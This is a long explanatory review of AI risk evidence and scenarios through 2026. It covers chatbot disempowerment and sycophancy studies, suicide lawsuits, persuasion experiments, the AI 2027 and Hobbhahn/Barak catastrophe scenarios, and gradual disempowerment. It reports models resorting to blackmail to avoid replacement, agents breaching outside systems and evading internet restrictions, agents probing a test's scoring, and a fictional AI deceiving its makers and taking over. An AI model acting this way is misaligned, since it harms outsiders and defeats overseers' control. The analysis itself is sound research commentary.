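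Barak's description fits the Shambaugh attack only if the agent's instructions did not change. A model that is told to be combative and overdoes it is still failing in a way related to its task. But OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own instructions, and Shambaugh thinks this one may have done so. An agent that slowly rewrites its instructions could follow them closely at every stage and still end up behaving in ways far from anything its operator wanted.

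Anthropic's blackmail experiment is the hardest case for Barak's view that current models lack goals unrelated to their task. In one version, the replacement model had the same goal as the model it was replacing, so the shutdown didn't threaten the task. Models still sometimes resorted to blackmail, although many did so less often. In those cases they seem to have been protecting themselves more than their work, which is close to having an unrelated goal. The contrived set-up limits how much this proves. Barak also doesn't define bounded misalignment precisely or prove that it is the usual kind.

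He also warns that bounded failures could do extreme harm as people give AI systems more important work. "Bounded" describes the model's aims, not the damage. He accepts that models may start to scheme as they become more capable, but expects careful monitoring to reveal it. AISI's exercise had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July.

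## Chatbots and the people who rely on them

By October 2025, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Most requests to chatbots are practical, such as fixing code or wording an email, but some people ask whether to leave a partner, whether the neighbours are spying on them, or whether to go on living. These conversations probably affect people's wellbeing more than anything else AI systems now do, for better and for worse.

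The most detailed evidence about the harm comes from Anthropic's users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

### What counts as disempowerment

The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really rank them that way. Or she might submit a public comment that the chatbot wrote at her request and that doesn't express her view.

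Under this definition, relying on a machine isn't disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill but still gets where she wants to go. Taking advice doesn't count as disempowering either, as when patients sensibly defer to doctors.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They rated three kinds on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe:

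- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot supports false beliefs. A severe case is confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user asks the chatbot to decide what is right or who is a good person. In a severe case, the user trusts its moral judgment above their own.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that ought to express their values, such as what to write to a partner. In a severe case, they do so across many parts of life.

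Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated and summarised the rest. Software then grouped similar summaries, so the researchers could see patterns without reading anyone's messages.

The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings on a separate set of conversations, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a loose check because the scale has only four levels, and a conversation that a person rates moderate and the model rates severe still passes.

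### How often it happens

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rate for action distortion as 1 in 6,000, and the rate for value judgment distortion was between the two. Anthropic stresses that the vast majority of conversations had no meaningful potential for any of these distortions.

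The rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user appeared severely vulnerable, for instance because of a mental health crisis.

Reality distortion typically began with a user describing a suspicion, rather than with the chatbot inventing something. The chatbot agreed emphatically ("CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN"), and the user came back with a bigger suspicion. Action distortion was more ordinary. People asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and returned for the next instruction.

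Some conversations also contained signs that harm had followed. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most expressed no regret. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message the AI had drafted. Some wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

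One estimate is based on a chatbot having an assumed 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rate, 76,000 of these would have severe potential for reality distortion, or about 530,000 a week. That would be 530,000 people a week if each conversation involved a different person, but only 76,000 if the same people had one every day. Both figures depend on other chatbots behaving like Claude and attracting similar users, which nobody has established.

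### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI has published numbers that count users directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users in a given week show each of three signs. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied the rates by 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
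|---|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers do not add up to a total. They are also a year old.

OpenAI acknowledges that rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a condition, and a detector catches every case but also flags one healthy user in 1,000. About ten of every eleven people it flags will be healthy. The same problem affects the rarest ratings in the Claude study.

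Even perfect counts would not show how much the chatbot contributed to these crises. Many people were psychotic or suicidal long before chatbots existed, and among 800 million users, many will be in crisis in any week. Some turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell. The figures do show that chatbots have to respond to a suicidal person more than a million times a week.

### Raine v. OpenAI

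Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of selling a defective product and failing to warn of its dangers.

The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide, gave him detailed instructions and advised him to hide his intentions from his family. As Orlins notes in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT brought up suicide six times as often as the son did, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

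OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer, summarised in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blames his "misuse" of the product, pointing out that its terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide. It also claims he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he asked for help had ignored him. It says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family's lawyer called this response disturbing.

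There appears to be no ruling or verdict yet on what caused his death. The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account of them.

Seven more suits reached California courts in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions. Tech Justice Law announced another three in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A year and a half earlier, Tuovinen had searched public databases of AI incidents for *Death by AI* and found only two suicides that a chatbot was suspected of causing. The increase is worrying, but publicity and lawyers' interest could account for part of it. Lawsuits also can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, or how often they prevent it.

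### Trials of loneliness and distress

Randomised trials can better separate the effects of chatbots from differences in who chooses to use them. In the best-known trial on loneliness, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks in 2024 and 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked.

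On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also spent less time with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so it may not have caused either change. Differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than open-ended conversations did. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how much to use the chatbot and may have used it so much because they were lonely.

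Other experiments found clearer benefits, at least in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues report that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube. But Sharma and colleagues cite two longer trials, one led by Hannah Rose Kirk and one by Lennart Luettgau, in which sustained use brought no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. In Luettgau's trial, people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no happier for it.

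The strongest results come from chatbots built for therapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested one called Therabot on 210 adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks while the rest waited. Depression scores, on a scale of 0 to 27, fell by 6.1 points among Therabot's users and 2.6 points among those waiting. The difference is roughly 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a depression treatment.

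Almost any treatment looks good compared with a waiting list, because people who are waiting know they are getting nothing. Clinicians also watched the conversations and could step in. So the trial shows what a specialised, supervised chatbot can do for people in distress, but provides little evidence about a general-purpose one that a teenager uses alone at night. Still, many people with depression never see a therapist, and for them a chatbot half as good as Therabot could be a large improvement.

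Chatbots can correct false beliefs as well as confirm them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and another in which a chatbot taught people about politics as effectively as searching the internet did. Whether a chatbot corrects or confirms false beliefs depends a good deal on how developers train and instruct the model.

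### Why training on approval favours flattery

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on human judgments. People compare answers and pick the one they prefer, and a second system, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

People often like being agreed with. Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A preference model trained on their choices learns to score flattery slightly higher, and a chatbot trained only to maximise that score would flatter every time, rather than 55% of the time. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.

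In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that praised people so extravagantly that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, and it concluded that these had probably weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check.

The Claude study suggests that users reward conversations that could disempower them, as well as compliments. The researchers examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of any of the three kinds, got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Users gave much lower ratings when they appeared to have acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it.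 A developer who relies on ratings would therefore learn about actions that users regret but miss the false beliefs they adopt.

In the same data, the share of conversations with such potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise might reflect changes in the models or in who was leaving ratings, but the researchers could not tell which.

The researchers also tested whether an ordinary preference model makes the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-rated ones. Selecting more strictly barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. This is mildly reassuring, because users seem to like such answers and a model trained to value honesty and harmlessness did not favour them. But it did not filter them out either,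 so developers would have to train against them deliberately.

Flattery can also damage relationships with other people. In an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to make up.

### What developers have changed

OpenAI revised ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians. It trained the model to recognise distress, avoid endorsing delusions and encourage users to spend time with other people, and it added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI estimates that the revised model's answers fall short of the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often than the August version's did. On difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and similar conditions, and from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm.

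Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI wrote the guidelines and ran the tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests measure only what the model writes, and nobody has published evidence on whether users in crisis are now safer.

Long conversations are a particular weakness, as OpenAI admitted in 2025. The Claude study found that delusions also tend to grow over many exchanges. OpenAI says its newer models stay reliable more than 95% of the time in difficult long conversations. It has since added "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, but for now it uses them only for the risk of self-harm or harm to others. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though Thubron notes that it loosened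 its restrictions on mental health topics a month later.

### What deliberate persuasion could achieve

In these cases nobody was trying to make the chatbot mislead people. A company, government or misaligned AI that wanted to change people's minds could do more. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive current AI is by having it compete against skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 British participants.

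Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. The table gives the average shift in opinion that each group of humans achieved relative to the controls, and how many points further AI moved people:

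| Human persuaders | Shift achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The group included four world champions, and the debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them. Their results improved by one point, which could easily be chance.

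The AI did no better than the coached debaters once the researchers held it to a debater's length and speed. It normally wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits in place, it also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, the more claims a persuader made, the more opinions shifted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier large experiments with a similar pattern, in which the amount of factual content mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual, although another study found that tailoring helped considerably.

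Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false. People therefore can't be relied on to protect themselves from a dishonest AI by noticing its errors.

AI also persuaded people to donate money. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. One pound is a small amount, and people may be more careful with a vote or their savings.

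Most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, the opinion shift from AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from humans had disappeared. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and most people would not give a political campaign 14 minutes of their attention.

A chatbot that someone consults every day already has their attention, and often their trust. Whoever controls it could have it return to a subject week after week, so the fading of each conversation's effect might protect people much less than it did in the experiment. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

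## Scenarios of a disorderly transition, checked against 2026

Society can usually deal with problems like a lying AI agent or a flattering chatbot if they come one at a time. Some researchers worry more about a period in which too many problems come at once for anyone to deal with them all. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Boaz Barak of Harvard and OpenAI both think that if the transition to advanced AI ends badly, this is probably how it will happen.

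### Catastrophe through chaos

Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes how he thinks a catastrophe would most plausibly happen. He does not claim that a catastrophe is the most likely outcome overall.

His story begins with AI that people can only partly rely on. In his timeline, an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and a year later companies run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. These systems are reliable enough that people trust them with important work and their owners gain an enormous advantage, but nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control.

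In Hobbhahn's scenario, small accidents happen regularly. Agents try to switch off their safeguards or deceive their users, and some failures cause financial losses or even deaths. People keep using the systems because they judge that the benefits outweigh the harm, and Hobbhahn thinks they would be right about the early systems. But companies apply the same reasoning to each stronger system and eventually deploy one that is too dangerous.

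The step from this kind of AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, which gives people time to influence what happens but keeps them under constant pressure. At least three companies are within six months of one another because researchers change jobs and secrets leak, so a company that paused to be careful would soon fall behind.

Institutions are too weak to relieve the pressure. The United States has no major law on the safety of the most advanced AI, and governments rely heavily on the companies' goodwill. The armed forces work with the companies but don't control them, so it is unclear who is responsible for what. Most citizens dislike AI, mainly because of its effect on jobs, but they can do little about it.

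Five dangers then become serious at about the same time:

- War breaks out because one country gains a lead in AI, or because another fears that it will.
- A country or a malicious group uses AI to do enormous harm, for example by creating a new pandemic.
- A company becomes too powerful for any government to control, and seizes power.
- A country with superintelligence uses it to dominate all the others.
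- Misaligned AI takes over.

Everyone acts for understandable reasons. Each company thinks it would be worse if a rival got there first, and each government fears the other country. Afterwards, they all blame someone else. Hobbhahn compares the mood to the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. He expects at least one of the dangers to end in irreversible catastrophe, but can't say which.

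How people fared would depend heavily on the scenario. A pandemic could kill billions but leave the survivors with governments they recognised, while a company that seized power might abolish elections but keep everyone fed. So even someone who accepts the whole argument can't infer from it how many people would die.

### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak's essay of July 2026 calls the same kind of failure a "hot mess", in which many smaller harms add up to a disaster without a single cause. He offers one example of how it could happen:

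1. People blame AI for heavy job losses, fairly or not, and turn against it.
2. Companies build fewer data centres. Computing power runs short, and they reserve it for their most profitable customers, which makes inequality worse.
3. Terrorists use AI to carry out a serious but not catastrophic attack.
4. The US government panics and stops the public from using new models. The best models now serve only AI research and national security.
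5. Rumours spread about these hidden models, partly because one or two of them act in the outside world without permission.
6. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret race of its own.
7. One side decides that it has a large but temporary lead, and strikes first.

In this scenario, the loss of people's livelihoods can lead to a threat to their lives even if nobody sets out to start a war and no superintelligence turns against humanity. Barak also worries that countries with nuclear weapons might use them before AI-based defences make those weapons useless.

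In Hobbhahn's scenario governments do too little, but in Barak's they also overreact. He fears wild swings in which a backlash keeps AI out of hospitals and self-driving cars while armies rush to adopt autonomous weapons. A badly designed restriction could then help cause the disaster.

### Ordinary people in AI 2027

Hobbhahn and Barak say little about daily life. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is far more detailed. Its scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. In it, an invented American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent.

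In the AI 2027 scenario, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026, while people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a great deal. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain releases a cheap model that is better than its typical employee, and firms almost stop hiring programmers. One in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend. Sixty per cent of the public disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. The government offers job training and unemployment insurance, and lets the AI race continue.

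In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's most advanced AI may be working against the company. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has two endings, and in each the committee votes 6 to 4.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the AI, which secretly designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to the government, takes over most work and pays for a luxurious basic income. Medicine cures most diseases and poverty disappears. The factories eventually run out of room, and in mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours. Drones hunt down the survivors.

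In the "slowdown" ending, the committee gives in to public pressure. Researchers shut the AI down and build models whose reasoning they can read. People still lose their jobs, but they receive a generous basic income, and poverty ends even in developing countries. Owners of AI shares become immensely rich. A small group of executives and officials controls the superintelligence, and the scenario leaves open whether they ever hand control back to elected bodies.

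| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Almost everyone dies in 2030 | People survive, and medicine advances quickly |
| Livelihood | Luxurious basic income until then | Enough for everyone, but very unequal wealth |
| Treatment | Apparently kind until the killing starts | Mostly good, under constant surveillance |
| Say over the future | Practically none after 2027 | Depends on a small committee |

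Until 2030, an ordinary person in the story would have trouble telling which of its two endings they were in. In both, AI systems in government handle the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to be replaced. So a generous income and polite machines don't show that people are safe. The endings differ in the AI's goals, which few people in the story can check.

### How sure are its authors?

The deaths in the race ending depend on the AI caring nothing for humans. The team is much less sure of this than the story suggests, and says nobody knows what goals such systems would have. When a reader questioned the extinction, one team member replied that the AI might quite plausibly care enough to keep almost everyone alive, perhaps with decent but strange and powerless lives. The team also concedes that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could make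 AI safe.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are also unsure about the dates. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought the advance from an AI that does most of a research engineer's job to one that is better than everyone at everything could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that rate, the 32 months predicted between the publication of *AI 2027* and superintelligence would become 49, moving the date from December 2027 to about May 2029. But the rate may well change, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier again.

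Another doubtful part of the grade is how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks it may have marked itself too harshly there, because in 2025 it overestimated the speed-up that already existed, which made later progress look small by comparison. Revenue has grown faster than in the story, where the leading company earns $35 billion in 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had already passed $65 billion.

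*Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog, credits the scenario with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he rewrote the scenario's text to make it more readable. The scenario's forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and the team considers the later ones much less well grounded. Good forecasts of benchmarks and revenue therefore don't make either ending much more believable.

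### An orderly alternative

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which things go better. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year." Several companies in several countries would keep improving AI, but slowly, and each side could check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

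Most people would hardly experience this as a slowdown. In the scenario that Rodriguez and Cox summarise from a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the US and China hold AI in the mid-2030s at a level that outperforms top experts. The AI "population" still doubles once or twice a year. The economy grows by around 85% in 2032–33, and countries then ration computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans still have jobs, compared with almost half today. Everyone else lives on a citizens' dividend that more than covers their material needs.

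Even an orderly transition would therefore end most paid work, but it would give people more time to adjust and governments a chance to find and correct mistakes before they become permanent. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%. If that catastrophe killed everyone, the expected death toll would be about 1.2 billion people.

The group gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the plan assumes leading politicians will, by 2028, see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can manage only with China, whereas most of them now see AI and China as separate problems. He also doubts that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would leave the technology in private hands, since nationalising the AI companies would be easier to explain to voters,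 many of whom dislike those companies.

### The breaches of 2026

The events of 2026 allow a first check of these scenarios, but only of their early stages. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Around 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked. According to OpenAI's report, it did not identify its agents as the probable attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

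Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had also breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters. The agents in the British government's exercise targeted real developers in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

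This fits Hobbhahn's picture of AI that misbehaves regularly but remains too useful to give up. It fits *AI 2027* less well, because the dangerous AI in that scenario doesn't try to escape, expecting to gain more power by seeming trustworthy. The real agents acted conspicuously and got caught, and most of what they did served the task they were working on. That is reassuring about their aims, but the breaches can't rule out an AI that is scheming patiently, since nobody would expect to have caught one yet.

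### Pauses and promises

The companies reacted more strongly than Hobbhahn had expected. He had thought it extremely unlikely that any AI company would voluntarily pause. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

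In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a broader pause on training and any use of tools by its most capable models. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

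Read literally, Hobbhahn's prediction was wrong. His defenders could reply that he was describing a later stage, when developers would have far more to lose by stopping, and that the August pauses were short and partial. Six days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported in February that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

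Companies paused training after incidents that are not known to have killed anyone, which is harder to reconcile with another of Hobbhahn's claims. A reader of *Catastrophe through Chaos* had objected that misaligned AI would very probably cause significant loss of life before superintelligence arrived, and that this would change how people responded. Hobbhahn answered that even severe loss of life would look small next to the benefits and give nobody a reason to pause.

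Some heads of AI companies also began to argue for a slower pace. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

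Governments have mostly done what Hobbhahn expected. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The European Union had already postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. New York State is an exception. Its binding law on the most advanced models takes effect in January 2027.

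The United States and China announced in September that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. This is more cooperation than either Hobbhahn or Barak describes. It could matter a great deal in a crisis, when each side might mistake an accident for an attack. But it doesn't limit what either country builds, and it falls far short of the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*.

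Most of the steps in Barak's chain had not happened. AI had not caused mass unemployment. Tom's Hardware reported that the four largest American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, largely on data centres, 77% more than the year before. Chinese companies were still publishing powerful models in September. Only the fifth step had happened, with agents acting in the outside world without permission. OpenAI also withheld its most dangerous hacking tools from the public, though no government had ordered it to. Barak offered the chain only as an example, so the missing steps are little evidence about whether he is right that the danger lies in many smaller harms adding up.

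### What would count against these stories?

A story with many possible triggers is hard to refute, because almost any bad news seems to fit it. If there is no war, the danger might still be a pandemic or a company that seizes power. Hobbhahn himself finds the scenario unsatisfying, because he can't say exactly how things go wrong or which problem to work on first.

Adding triggers does raise the probability that something goes wrong, but by less than it might seem. Suppose each of his five dangers has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

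1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If each of Hobbhahn's dangers has a 10% chance and they all have the same cause, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one happening is only 10%. They share some causes, such as the race between companies, so the true figure would probably be between 10% and what it would be if the dangers were independent. Nobody knows whether 10% is close to right for any of them.

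A vivid, detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. If each of Barak's seven steps had a 70% chance of happening once the previous steps had, the whole sequence would have only about an 8% chance. The chance of some disorderly catastrophe is much higher than the chance of any particular one, but it is also much harder to estimate.

The argument depends on two assumptions that could turn out to be false. The first is that AI will become powerful before anyone can control it reliably, so a convincing method of controlling superintelligence would badly weaken the argument. The second is that developers will compete closely. If one developer pulled far ahead, or progress slowed for a decade, companies would have less reason to take risks, although a single dominant developer would increase the danger of a power grab.

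The most useful test is how people respond to near misses. A company staying paused for months while a rival released something better would count heavily against Hobbhahn, as would the United States and China allowing inspections of each other's data centres. So would a run of years in which AI became more capable and serious incidents became rarer. The companies abandoning the September accord the first time it cost them money would count in his favour.

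By this standard, the events of 2026 support his description of the conditions more than his conclusion. AI was partly reliable, competition was close and the law was weak. METR's later finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research also makes the time pressure more plausible. But companies did respond to warnings, and governments started to talk. The Cold War, which he uses as a comparison, also had many possible triggers and ended without a nuclear war. Russia in the 1990s, though, shows that overlapping crises can kill many people even when nobody intends it.

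### Barak's optimism and his doubts about a pause

Barak thinks the transition will more likely than not go well. He expects that AI systems will be able to monitor one another and that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. For example, a hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install its updates and watch its network all night. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he wants better detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

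Barak expects democracy to protect people's livelihoods. Voters of both American parties fear and dislike AI, so a government could hardly ignore widespread economic pain, and AI-driven growth would help pay for a larger safety net. This assumes that elections still work, and Barak also worries that they might not. A government that once needed thousands of officials to go after its opponents could instead use AI systems, which would never resign or leak information.

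Barak also believes that giving the public access to advanced models is safer than keeping them inside companies and armies, because millions of users notice failures that a closed group might miss. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this view, since it came from a test inside a company. But wide access also gives criminals better tools. He answers that monitoring can deter them. A North Korean intelligence officer might risk a refusal from an American model, but would be much more careful if asking for help could expose the whole plan.

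A pause is one possible response to a transition that is moving too fast, but Barak points out that the word could mean stopping anything from the training of larger models to the use of existing ones. He thinks the best reason for a pause is to let safety research catch up, and is less convinced that society would use the time to adapt. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have responded slowly to climate change for decades, and AI may be more like climate change.

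A pause could even make the race worse. If companies could not train new models but could still sell existing ones, they might compete harder for customers before training resumed. Countries might push their research as close as possible to the agreed limit. The leading companies could also gain from a pause that stopped others from catching up, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb.

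Checking compliance would also be difficult. Safety research can look a lot like research on making AI more capable, and a cheater might disguise training a new model as running an old one. Inspections strict enough to catch this could give the inspectors a dangerous amount of power. Barak nevertheless wants more research on verification and thinks a verified pause should remain an option. He was pleasantly surprised that *Plan A* would make AI research fully transparent and spread the technology widely, since people sometimes assume that a pause has to concentrate power.

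## Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of their future without a war, a pandemic or a coup, and without anyone intending it. Companies might give work to AI because it is cheaper, and officials might follow its advice because it is usually right, until human decisions made little difference. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in the most detail. "Gradual" means that there is no decisive moment, but the process could still be quick, since societies have changed radically within a few years.

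### The argument

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and partly because all three depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Economies, cultures and states already reward some things that hurt people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
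5. People who lose influence over one of the three find it harder to keep their influence over the others.
6. If people lose influence over all three, they can no longer command resources or change what happens, and eventually they may not be able to feed themselves.

None of this requires misaligned AI. People could lose influence because of what companies and governments chose to ask AI systems to do, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

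In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. The economy largely consists of people making things for other people. Suppose AI made the economy ten times larger while household spending only doubled. People could buy twice as much, but the share of GDP they spend would fall from 70% to 14%, and most firms would have little reason to care what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people become poor while the economy grows rapidly, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

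Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to die out with them. This limits how harmful beliefs can become. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could remove that limit. A fairly harmless early example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in other companies' models.

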